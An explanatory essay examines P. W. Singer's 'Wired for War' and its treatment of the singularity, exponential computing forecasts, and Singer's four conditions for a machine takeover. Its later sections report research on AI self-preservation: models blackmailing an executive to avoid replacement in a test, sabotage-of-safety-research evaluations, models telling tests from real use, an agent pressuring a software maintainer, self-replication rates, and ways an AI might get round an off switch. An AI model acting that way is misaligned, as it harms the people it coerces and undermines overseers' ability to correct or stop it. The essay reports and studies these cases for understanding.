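# P. W. Singer on the singularity and superintelligent machines in "Wired for War"

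## The book and the idea of the singularity in 2009

*Wired for War* (2009), by the American political scientist P. W. Singer, is about the spread of drones and ground robots through the United States armed forces after 2001 and their effects on war, politics and law. Two of its twenty-two chapters cover broader subjects, one exponential growth in computing and the other the chance that robots might turn on people. Both subjects are closely related to the idea of the singularity, a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people make change too fast and too strange to foresee. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and inventors had been discussing that idea for decades.

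Singer was 34 at the time. Tychostup, who interviewed him for the magazine *Chronogram*, called him the youngest senior fellow ever at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. He directed its 21st Century Defense Initiative, and he had coordinated the defence policy task force of Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, according to his biography, *About P.W. Singer*. He had trained in government, not engineering, and his two earlier books were about private military companies and child soldiers. A senior professor had told him to quit graduate school and write for Hollywood if he wanted to study companies that rent out soldiers, and a Harvard professor had told him that he was making up the child soldiers. In Berch and Singer's *P.W. Singer, Wired For War* (2009), a public discussion on the online community the WELL, he recalled also being warned that a serious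 book about robots, which many people took for science fiction, would ruin his career.

### Two parts and two chapters

The first part, "The Change We Are Creating", has nine chapters on the machines, their history and the people who build them. Singer opened it with the war in Iraq. The American invasion force of 2003 had no robots on the ground. There were 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 by the end of 2005 and about 5,000 by the end of 2006. The projection for the end of 2008 was up to 12,000. The armed forces had 5,331 drones by 2008, almost twice their number of manned aircraft.

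Few of these machines had much intelligence of their own. A soldier used joysticks to steer SWORDS, the first armed robot built to roam a battlefield, and fired its gun by remote control. The army even asked the maker of PackBot, a bomb-disposal robot, to remove some of the robot's artificial intelligence software. Others were more independent. Global Hawk, a spy plane, took off and flew its mission after an operator clicked a mouse, and a radar-guided gun shot down incoming mortar shells faster than people could react. The gun apparently once misidentified an American helicopter over Baghdad as a rocket and locked on to it.

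The second part, "What Change Is Creating for Us", has thirteen chapters on the consequences. According to the page *The Book* on Singer's website, the main ones are that wars will become easier to start, the moral and psychological barriers to killing will fall, and the code of honour that binds soldiers together will erode. These consequences do not require a machine that can think, because a remote-controlled aircraft with a pilot in Nevada is enough to cause them.

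Chapter 4, "To Infinity and Beyond: The Power of Exponential Trends", comes between a primer on how robots work and a chapter on the next generation of military machines. The best-known exponential trend in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019) traces it to a 1965 article by Gordon Moore and describes how futurists used it to predict computers with the capacity of a human brain. According to a law-journal review also titled *Wired for War*, Singer argued that exponential advances in computing could lead to thinking and feeling robots in the not-too-distant future. In his 2009 talks, he spoke of a billionfold rise in computing power.

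Chapter 21, "A Robot Revolt? Talking About Robot Ethics", is the last before the conclusion. Singer explained its purpose in Brookings' *The 3 laws may not be enough to guide robot warriors*. He said nobody can write a book about robots without facing the question of a revolt, so he asked scientific and military experts how likely they thought one was. He did not expect one any time soon. In TechRadar's *'When are the metal ones coming for me?'*, he named four conditions that would have to hold before machines could take over.

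The publisher's free sample of the book ends after chapter 2, so it includes neither of these chapters. The openly available sources for Singer's own words on their subjects are his talks, articles and interviews from around the time of publication.

### The prototype rule

In his author's note, Singer described nearly four years of research. He went through twenty years of each military branch's professional journals and the archives of the major technology journals. He interviewed robot scientists, four-star generals, nineteen-year-old specialists, drone pilots who had never left the United States, human rights activists, science-fiction writers and a group of Iraqi insurgents. Some interviewees asked him not to print their names.

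He also explained why he thought forecasts fail. People outside science often ignore what is technically feasible. Scientists know what is feasible but tend to be too hopeful, especially about war. Franklin, Edison, Nobel and Einstein each believed that their inventions would end it. Both groups also overlook how social change can redirect a technology, which makes many futures possible. His remedies were to rely on facts instead of hopes or fears, draw on both technical and social science, reason soundly, and take sceptics' doubts seriously. From these he drew the rule that the book would include only technologies "either operating now or already at the prototype stage".

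The rule is easy to keep for drones and bomb-disposal robots. It fits badly with any discussion of superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking, because nobody had a prototype of one in 2009. Applied strictly, the rule would have kept both superintelligence and a chapter on robot revolt out of the book.

Singer had two ways around the difficulty. He could extrapolate from something that already existed, such as the growth in computing power, or he could report what experts expected. Extrapolating from computing power starts with something measurable, the number of transistors on a chip, but getting from there to intelligence needs a separate argument. Expert opinion has a different weakness. Singer defended his heavy use of stories by saying that "one story may be an anecdote, but a collection of them is data". That is fair when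 drone pilots describe their working day. But when roboticists describe machines that nobody has built, a collection of interviews is data about what roboticists expect, and Singer had just warned that scientists' predictions tend to be optimistic.

Singer's favourite example of a failed forecast, though, was too pessimistic. On 9 October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers began assembling theirs the same day. An author with that story in mind would be slow to rule out thinking machines merely because nobody had built one yet.

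### From Good to Kurzweil

The modern argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is close to what later writers mean by superintelligence. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine would be better at it than people are. It could build a successor more capable than itself, the successor could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

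The argument's weak point is its assumption that each machine can manage the next step of improvement. If every gain in intelligence makes the next one harder to find, the chain can slow down instead of exploding. John Payne, one of Singer's readers, raised a related point in Morris, Singer and Payne's *P.W. Singer, Wired For War* (2009), a later part of the WELL discussion. Singer had written discussion questions for book clubs, including "Do you believe in the idea of the Singularity?", and Payne answered no. He wrote that a machine that could pass for a person in conversation need not be extraordinarily intelligent, want to become so, or have any idea how to design a machine that is. Good's definition partly avoids this objection, because his machine surpasses people at everything, including design. Payne's objection is relevant to whether a machine with only human-level intelligence would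 ever get that far.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its now familiar name. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded". He noted that John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased von Neumann as saying that accelerating progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity.

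He saw four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users can be considered superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He attributed its consequences to speed. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection works, but people can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run these simulations even faster would be as different from people as people are from other animals, which is why he thought the aftermath so hard to predict.

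Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this unusually precise estimate on hardware progress. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the computers of the day short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come. If it was possible at all, he did not think governments could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage that rivals would seize. This was probably the part of the argument most familiar to a defence scholar.

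The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Behind the definition stands what he named the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress in general is exponential and that its rate itself increases. By his models the rate doubles every decade. The whole twentieth century then amounts to about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first to something like 20,000 years. The sum comes out if each decade gets credit for the pace it reaches at its end, twice that of 2000 for the first decade, four times for the second, and so on:

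10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If the pace rises smoothly through each decade, the total is nearer 14,800. That difference hardly matters compared with the premise that the rate of "progress" doubles, which is much harder to check than Moore's law because progress, unlike transistors, can't be counted.

Kurzweil expected growth to look almost vertical "before the middle of this century". He added that it would remain mathematically finite, so the break would be in human experience rather than in the curve itself. Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* gives his date as around 2045. When Singer's book appeared in 2009, Good's deadline had passed with his prediction unfulfilled, the period Vinge predicted had begun four years earlier, and Kurzweil's date was about 36 years away.

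### Three meanings of one word

The dates are hard to compare partly because the authors were predicting slightly different things. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* warns that people use the word in many different ways. It defines the singularity strictly, as an unprecedented break in human history that is set off by AI comprehensively more intelligent than people, is complete within about a decade, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. Much writing on the subject includes only one or two of these elements.

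In the sense that comes from Good, the singularity is an intelligence explosion. Machines improve machines, people fall behind, and the outcome depends on whether anyone can still control the result. A robot revolt fits this picture because the interests of people and machines can diverge. Superintelligence does not require such an explosion, so a sceptic about the singularity can still expect superintelligence. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that people might reach machines of superhuman intelligence without any runaway, by programming much of it "painfully ourselves". The effects on society might then be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists predicted.

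Kurzweil expected people and machines to merge. "There will be no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine", he wrote. He thought the merged civilisation would still be human in the sense that mattered to him, as a species that seeks to extend its reach. On that view, whether the machines will turn on people is a much less pressing question, since people have become part of the machines. Vinge stood somewhere between the two camps. Two of his four routes involve enhancing human beings, and he suspected that these would be easier than pure AI, but he did not think they clearly guaranteed safety. He pointed out that people are shaped by an evolutionary history of deadly competition, and that a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

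The loosest meaning of "singularity" is any break in history after which the old rules no longer apply, with or without superintelligence. Singer used the word this way. In remarks published in The Network Portrait, he observed that drone crews fight a war and go home at the end of the day, and that the most dangerous part of that day is the drive to and from work. He called this "a breakpoint in history, a singularity, so to speak", and added that it had already arrived. He described the same kind of revolution to his readers on the WELL. In Berch and Singer, he told them that historians would compare the arrival of robots in war to the invention of the atomic bomb, though they need not worry about the Terminator at the door. He thought the change might prove even bigger than the bomb because robots changed who did the fighting as well as how people fought, which earlier weapons had already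 changed.

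## Moore's law and the billionfold forecast

Singer argued that the robots of 2009 were only a beginning, largely on the basis of a forecast that military systems would be a billion times more powerful within 25 years. In his Carnegie Council talk of 11 February 2009, also titled *Wired for War*, he compared the machines then in use to the Model T Ford and the Wright brothers' aircraft. He based the forecast on chips doubling in computing power every two years, and he wanted the audience to take it literally, as the power of an iPhone multiplied by a billion.

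He repeated the figure elsewhere that year. In TechRadar he applied it to the Predator drone as well as the iPhone, provided Moore's law held. Jordan, in *Predators?*, reported the same forecast for 2034 from an Air Force Association meeting in September. But doubling every two years, or at any similar rate, would not produce a billionfold increase by then.

### Thirty doublings

Something that doubles at regular intervals grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings. Twenty-five years contain twelve and a half intervals of two years, so the gain is

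2^12.5 ≈ 5,800

and Singer's figure is more than 170,000 times too high. A more generous version of Moore's law does not rescue it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, Moore observed a doubling every year in 1965 and revised it to every two years a decade later. Others then pointed out that the speed of the fastest chips would double roughly every eighteen months.

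| Time to double | Doublings in 25 years | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12.5 | about 5,800 |
| 18 months | 16.7 | about 100,000 |
| 12 months | 25 | about 34 million |
| 10 months | 30 | about 1.07 billion |

A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, which would have to come every ten months to meet the forecast. At the two-year rate Singer gave, they would take sixty years, until about 2069.

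In TechRadar, Singer also said that even if Moore's law slowed and progress went only one percent as fast as in the last few decades, robots would still have computers "a mere 1,000,000 times more powerful". This is less accurate than his original claim. At one percent of the pace, computing power would go through about 0.3 of a doubling in 25 years, growing by a factor of about 1.2. Perhaps he meant one percent of the final result, but one percent of a billion is ten million. A millionfold gain takes twenty doublings, which is two-thirds of the thirty needed for a billionfold gain.

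The second error matters more because it suggests that a slowdown would barely affect the forecast. But exponential growth is so sensitive to its rate that a pace one-third slower removes 99.9 percent of the gain.

Singer's immediate conclusion was that the Pentagon had to start discussing things that people used to discuss only at science-fiction conventions. This did not depend on a billionfold gain, since a gain of several thousand times would be reason enough. He also did not present himself as a forecaster. When a member of the Carnegie Council audience asked how robot wars would play out, he said he was "really loath to go into long-term projections", because people tend to make them badly.

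### Where the billion probably came from

Ten months before the talk, Kurzweil had also published a forecast of a billionfold gain in 25 years. The Christian Science Monitor ran his article in April 2008 as *Expect exponential progress*, and The Kurzweil Library lists it under its original *Washington Post* title, *Making the World A Billion Times Better* (2008). He compared the computer that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had in 1965, which filled a building and cost $11 million in 2008 dollars, with a mobile phone four decades later. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so a dollar bought a billion times as much computation. He predicted another billionfold gain per dollar in the next 25 years.

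The first billionfold increase had taken about forty years, a doubling every sixteen months. To fit the second into 25, growth has to speed up. Kurzweil (2001) proposed a mechanism for this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. In his account, engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, which makes growth exponential. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, so the rate of growth rises too. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth such method, after mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 without stopping the wider trend.

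Kurzweil's evidence was a plot of the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. Doubling every year for 25 years multiplies the speed by only 34 million. But if the doubling time shrinks smoothly over those years, from twelve months to about eight and a half, the speed grows by a factor of a billion. The billionfold figure is therefore consistent with Kurzweil's premises, whether or not they are true, but not with the premise Singer gave.

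Singer most likely took the billionfold figure from Kurzweil, or from someone repeating him, and attached it to the better-known two-year doubling. This is an inference, since Singer named no source for the number in either the talk or the TechRadar interview. Their measures also differed slightly. Kurzweil meant computation per dollar, while Singer meant the power of a given device, and these match only if spending on each device's computer stays the same.

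### Kurzweil's predictions about war

Kurzweil was familiar with Singer's field. In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, Kurzweil (1993) had already used Moore's law to think about twenty-first-century warfare, and in late 2004 he gave a keynote address to the US Army's science conference in Orlando. According to *Army Wages War on Modern Menaces* (2004), a press report from the conference, he predicted computers thousands of times smarter than human brains and an end to most pollution and poverty. His one warning was about biological weapons engineered for genocide.

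He went into more detail in *Robot wars*, an interview with Ball (2005) for Nature News. He said there was no reason for people to sit inside weapons they could control from a virtual-reality environment. The weapons could then be smaller, be exposed to greater risks and do without life support, though they would depend on secure communications. He expected swarms of tiny engineered devices to carry out attacks within ten years, and machines to match human intelligence within 25. Within twenty years, he thought, a commander would probably tell her swarm "Take that hill" and leave the tactics to the machines. He noted that soldiers were hesitant to give machines tactical authority, but thought the line between tactical and strategic decisions would move as the machines improved.

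Much of this resembles what Singer described four years later, and Kurzweil's record on the subject was respectable. *Machines of Loving Grace* acknowledges that in 1999 he predicted drones would be commonplace in military conflicts by 2009. It also notes that in 2010 he put his overall accuracy at 86 percent, and that some independent estimates were much lower.

Kurzweil and Singer disagreed about how the machines would affect politics. Kurzweil thought that wars between states would become rarer, because decentralised communication spreads democracy and democracies tend not to fight each other. Asked about American casualties in Iraq, he told Ball that around a thousand Americans had died in recent wars, compared with roughly 100,000 in Vietnam. Singer worried about this fall in casualties. A former assistant secretary of defense had told him that people are more likely to support force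 "if they view it as costless".

### Objections to extrapolation

In 2005 the economist John Quiggin accepted the trend in computing but questioned how much it would add to economic growth. His review of Kurzweil's book, *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), posted on the blog Crooked Timber, started from a doubling every two years, or about a thousandfold gain in twenty years. He saw two possible results. Computers might do mostly the same things as before, very fast and at almost no cost, so their contribution to economic growth would gradually fall to zero. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, each of which would then improve at the speed of computing. This had already happened in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent around 1990.

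Quiggin suspected that many problems behave like weather forecasting, where steady improvements in performance need exponential growth in computation. If each equal improvement in a forecast takes twice as much computing as the last, Singer's thirty doublings yield only thirty equal improvements, and a computer a billion times more powerful is far less than a billion times better at predicting rain. Quiggin first called such problems "polynomial", and his readers corrected the term to "exponential", but the mistake does not affect the argument. He did not rule out a transformation, and he thought even a small chance of very rapid growth was worth planning for.

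A computer as a whole also speeds up less than its processor. Robb Lutton's company had sold graphics software to printers for thirteen years. In a comment on Quiggin's earlier draft, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he wrote that the company's jobs ran twice as fast about every ten years, not every two. Processors had improved quickly, but memory, disks and the connections between them had not. At Lutton's rate, speed rises less than sixfold in 25 years. The problem is worse for a drone, because a better chip doesn't improve its engine, fuel supply or radio link.

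Other critics challenged the law of accelerating returns itself. Kurzweil had charted milestones from the first cells to modern technology, with ever shorter gaps between them. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that the chart is only a linear countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. People who choose milestones know the recent past best and divide it most finely, so they would find shrinking gaps in whatever century they lived. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, projected the acceleration forward and found that after fifteen cycles, about 27 years ahead, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into some eight hours. He accepted that Moore's law had held for a long time in its own domain, but thought exponential trends led to absurdities when people applied them uncritically to history as a whole.

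### The forecast in 2026

Singer's forecast of a billionfold increase requires computing power to multiply by about 2.3 each year. At that rate, it would be about 1.3 million times greater in 2026 than in 2009, compared with about 360 times greater if it doubled every two years.

Chips are closest to what Singer was talking about. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. If that pace had held for all seventeen years, the gain would be about 900 times. That is more than the usual version of Moore's law would give, but less than a thousandth of the gain on Singer's path.

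The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown far faster than Singer predicted. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). AlexNet, an image-recognition system from September 2012, took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train. Grok 4, released in July 2025 and the largest training run known to Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10^26. That is a billionfold increase in under thirteen years, about half the time Singer allowed.

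The growth in training compute does not vindicate Singer, because most of it came from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5 times a year. Combined with the 49 percent annual improvement in chips, that gives growth of about 5.2 times a year, close to the measured 5 times for leading language models since 2020. Companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, whereas Singer expected the billionfold increase to fit inside a phone or a Predator drone. Training also happens before anyone uses the model, so a drone that runs one on board has only the computing power of the chips it carries.

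Ability is a third quantity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures it by time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a faster doubling, every four months. It describes a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

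A doubling every four months is an eightfold increase each year, compared with fivefold for training compute and about 1.5-fold for chip performance per dollar. Better training is part of the reason. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, has worked especially well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress is slower where success is hard to define. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none useful.

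METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Everyday work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

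Whether ability is growing exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of the horizon adds about the same amount of difficulty. Epoch AI's index of general capability, compiled from many benchmarks, shows a similar pattern. Its leading score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while training compute multiplied. On these scales progress looks much as Quiggin suspected, with exponential growth in computing producing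 steady gains, whereas on METR's scale of hours it looks exponential. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can settle the matter, because none has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

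## Singer's four conditions for a machine takeover

Singer thought a machine would need much more than processing power to turn on people. In May 2009, as the film *Terminator Salvation* reached cinemas, the magazine *Slate* asked him whether a robot revolt like the one in the films could really happen. In the story Skynet, an American military AI, starts a nuclear war after its frightened operators try to take it offline. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, answered that a machine like Skynet could take over only if four conditions held:

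1. The machines have a survival instinct or a will to power.
2. They are more intelligent than people but have no positive human qualities, such as empathy or ethics.
3. They can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help.
4. People have no useful fail-safes, meaning ways to stop, override or correct the machines.

Singer did not think any of the four conditions held. Military robots existed to take risks in place of soldiers, so a survival instinct would defeat their purpose. One officer told him that when a PackBot dies, nobody has to write to its mother. Singer accepted that machines might eventually surpass human intelligence but called this "by no means certain". His Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from the company that made the PackBot, could not reason its way out from under his sofa. Researchers in "social robotics" were also trying to give machines the qualities that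 an evil robot would have to lack.

As an example of machines' dependence on people, Singer told TechRadar that the Global Hawk spy plane could fly from New York to London, search the city for a terrorist and fly home on its own, but people still had to fuel and repair it. He hoped that a generation raised on Terminator films would see the use of fail-safes. He also repeated a roboticists' joke that the machines' Microsoft software would crash just as they were about to take over.

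These are good reasons to think that no takeover was possible in 2009. They remain reassuring over time only if each condition is necessary, because then blocking any one of them would prevent a takeover.

### Other versions of the list

Singer gave a slightly different list in the interview used in Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won’t Ever Happen*. It leaves out intelligence without empathy and adds that the machines would have to gain their advantages before people noticed. He thought this unlikely, because "semi-super-intelligent" robots would come before superintelligent ones and someone would push back at each stage. But he conceded that exponential progress might become too fast for people to see.

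A machine takeover probably doesn't require surprise, since people can notice a danger and still fail to stop it. Singer gave a reason they might fail when he told Gizmodo that researchers could stop work on dangerous systems as long as they also stopped war, capitalism and the human instinct for science.

The British social scientist Perri 6 (the numeral is his surname) had drawn up his own list ten years earlier. According to Whitby (2000), in *The possibility of robot domination*, its main items were vast knowledge of the real world and the capacity for judgement and collective action. In 6's view, judgement requires analogy and lateral thinking as well as analysis, and purely rational agents find it harder to cooperate than agents with a shared culture. To acquire both abilities, robots would have to become "machine persons" who take a full part in human society. Any power they gained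 would then be much like the power people gain legitimately, so 6 considered the idea of a takeover incoherent.

Whitby called this a powerful argument but did not think it ruled out a takeover. He thought knowledge might be hard but not impossible for robots to acquire, and he saw no reason why purely rational robots could not judge and cooperate well enough to gain power over people. Acquiring knowledge now looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in 1999, because language models learn a great deal from text that people have already written.

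Whitby was just as critical of those who thought a takeover inevitable. The roboticist Kevin Warwick had argued that superior intelligence would be enough to give machines power. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby replied that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies, and that almost every writer on the subject had left out motivation. Dominating people would take a lot of effort, and he saw no reason why machines would make that effort unless someone programmed them to. Singer's list, unlike 6's, includes motivation.

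### The survival instinct

The best-known argument that a machine needs no survival instinct appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, fifteen months before Singer's *Slate* article. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, unless designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

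Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. The argument is that very different goals give a capable agent the same subgoals. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still operating, so it has a reason to keep operating even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no such urge to fill out their tax returns, though they have good reasons to do it whatever else they want from life.

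This argument also applies to robots built to be destroyed. If a robot could plan and its only goal was to clear as many roadside bombs as possible, it would blow itself up when that cleared more bombs than carrying on, as its designers intended. It would also have a reason to avoid anyone who tried to switch it off halfway down the road. The real PackBot had no such reason, because a soldier steered it and it did not plan.

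In 2015 the argument reached the American military's journal, *Joint Force Quarterly*. In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) quoted Omohundro's warning that a goal-driven system would resist being turned off. They pointed out that computer worms such as "I Love You" and "Code Red" had affected economies and defence departments around the world with no hostility or political aims of their own, only simple goals assigned by people. The worms show that software can do harm without malice, but the people who wrote them intended harm, so the worms are weak evidence that a machine with a harmless goal would become dangerous.

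The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an agent can have many goals at once. Staying in operation may serve one of them and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Self-preservation would lead to a takeover only if the agent protected itself even when this caused a catastrophe, which would frustrate many goals. The argument from self-preservation to takeover therefore needs further assumptions about what the agent values and how strongly.

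Thorstad's reply gives reason to think a takeover is less likely than the simple version of instrumental convergence suggests, but it does not show that a machine would need a survival instinct, as Singer's condition requires. A machine could do without one if it had another reason to keep running that outweighed everything else it valued.

### Tests of self-preservation

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, tested this on 16 leading AI models by giving each one control of a fictional firm's email. In the main experiment, each model was told to promote American interests. Emails then showed that the firm was changing direction and would replace the model that day, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and most of the other models did so in more than half. When the researchers removed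 both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail stopped.

The setting was highly artificial. Anthropic had deliberately closed off the ethical ways for a model to achieve its goal, and it knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. Experiments of this kind also have a statistical problem. If researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat didn't cause it, because they selected the original scenario for its extreme result.

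Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to avoid this problem in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They varied twelve features of eleven simulated settings independently of one another and collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models. If instrumental convergence is right, six of the features should matter, including a threat to the AI and a conflict between its goals and people's. The other six, such as the date or the wording of general instructions, should matter less.

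The two groups explained about equal shares of the changes in behaviour. A threat to the AI was not among the strongest influences. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving a model an explicit goal, or making that goal conflict with people's, each raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. Telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of also had a large effect. These results support a modest version of instrumental convergence, in which goals matter but self-preservation has no special importance. The equal split depends partly on which features the researchers chose, and much of the misbehaviour they counted was fairly mild.

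Anthropic has since trained the blackmail out of its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced it mainly to safety training that had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and hardly prepared the models to act on their own. In the test, a model apparently treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave, an expectation it had most likely learned from science fiction. Singer had hoped that the Terminator films would teach people to build fail-safes, but such stories may also have taught machines how a threatened AI acts.

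The researchers trained models on documents about the values they wanted Claude to have and on new stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. That score is less reassuring if the training resembled the test too closely, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on similar dilemmas suppressed blackmail on the test without improving behaviour much elsewhere.

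AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 other scenarios, including some in which the research threatened the model's own continued operation. None of the four Claude models tested started any sabotage. When the researchers placed the models partway through a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. But when asked, all four could reliably tell the tests from real use, so they might behave differently in real use.

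### Intelligence without empathy

Singer doubted that a machine would become more intelligent than people and yet have no good qualities. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis challenges this view by holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could use that skill to help people, to calculate the digits of pi or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He thought a goal like counting sand would be easier to build than a human-like set of values. If he was right, a machine could be dangerous without anyone removing its empathy, because it would have none unless someone succeeded in building it in.

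Some philosophers would object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and want to do it. Bostrom answers that a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. A better reply is that the thesis concerns which machines are possible, not which ones people will build, and developers have strong reasons to build machines that treat them well. Anthropic's success in changing its models' behaviour suggests that values can respond to deliberate training, although a change in behaviour does not prove a change in values.

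A takeover may not require machines to lack empathy. In Warwick's version, which Whitby criticised, the machines rule because they know best. A machine that cared about people could decide to overrule them for their own good, especially if it was confident that it knew what was good for them.

### Fuel, repairs and human labour

A machine might get people to refuel its aircraft by paying, persuading or threatening them, as human rulers do. Singer recognised this, noting that Skynet manipulates and blackmails people into doing what it needs. He told TechRadar that it could, for example, email false orders to military units.

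Software agents have already put pressure on real people. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes an agent that submitted code to a public software project, then published a personal attack on the maintainer who rejected it, to get him to change his mind. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Both cases show that an agent can affect people outside its task without having a body, though neither resembled a takeover.

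Machines have also become better at some of the skills they would need to reproduce. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, with no evidence that models try to replicate themselves spontaneously. This kind of reproduction only copies software, and the copies still need chips, electricity and buildings that people make and maintain.

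That physical dependence is the best defence of Singer's condition. A machine that killed everyone before it could replace their labour would soon stop working, and people who discovered what it was doing could refuse to help. Machines would therefore need independence to wage a war of extermination like Skynet's, but not to gain control over people, provided that enough people kept working, willingly or not.

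### The off switch

Singer told Gizmodo that people who grew up with the Terminator films would surely think of adding a fail-safe switch, but that a brilliant AI might find a way around it. He said the armed forces also have a reason to make a switch hard to use, because they would not want a robot that reached Osama bin Laden to have one on its back that he could press.

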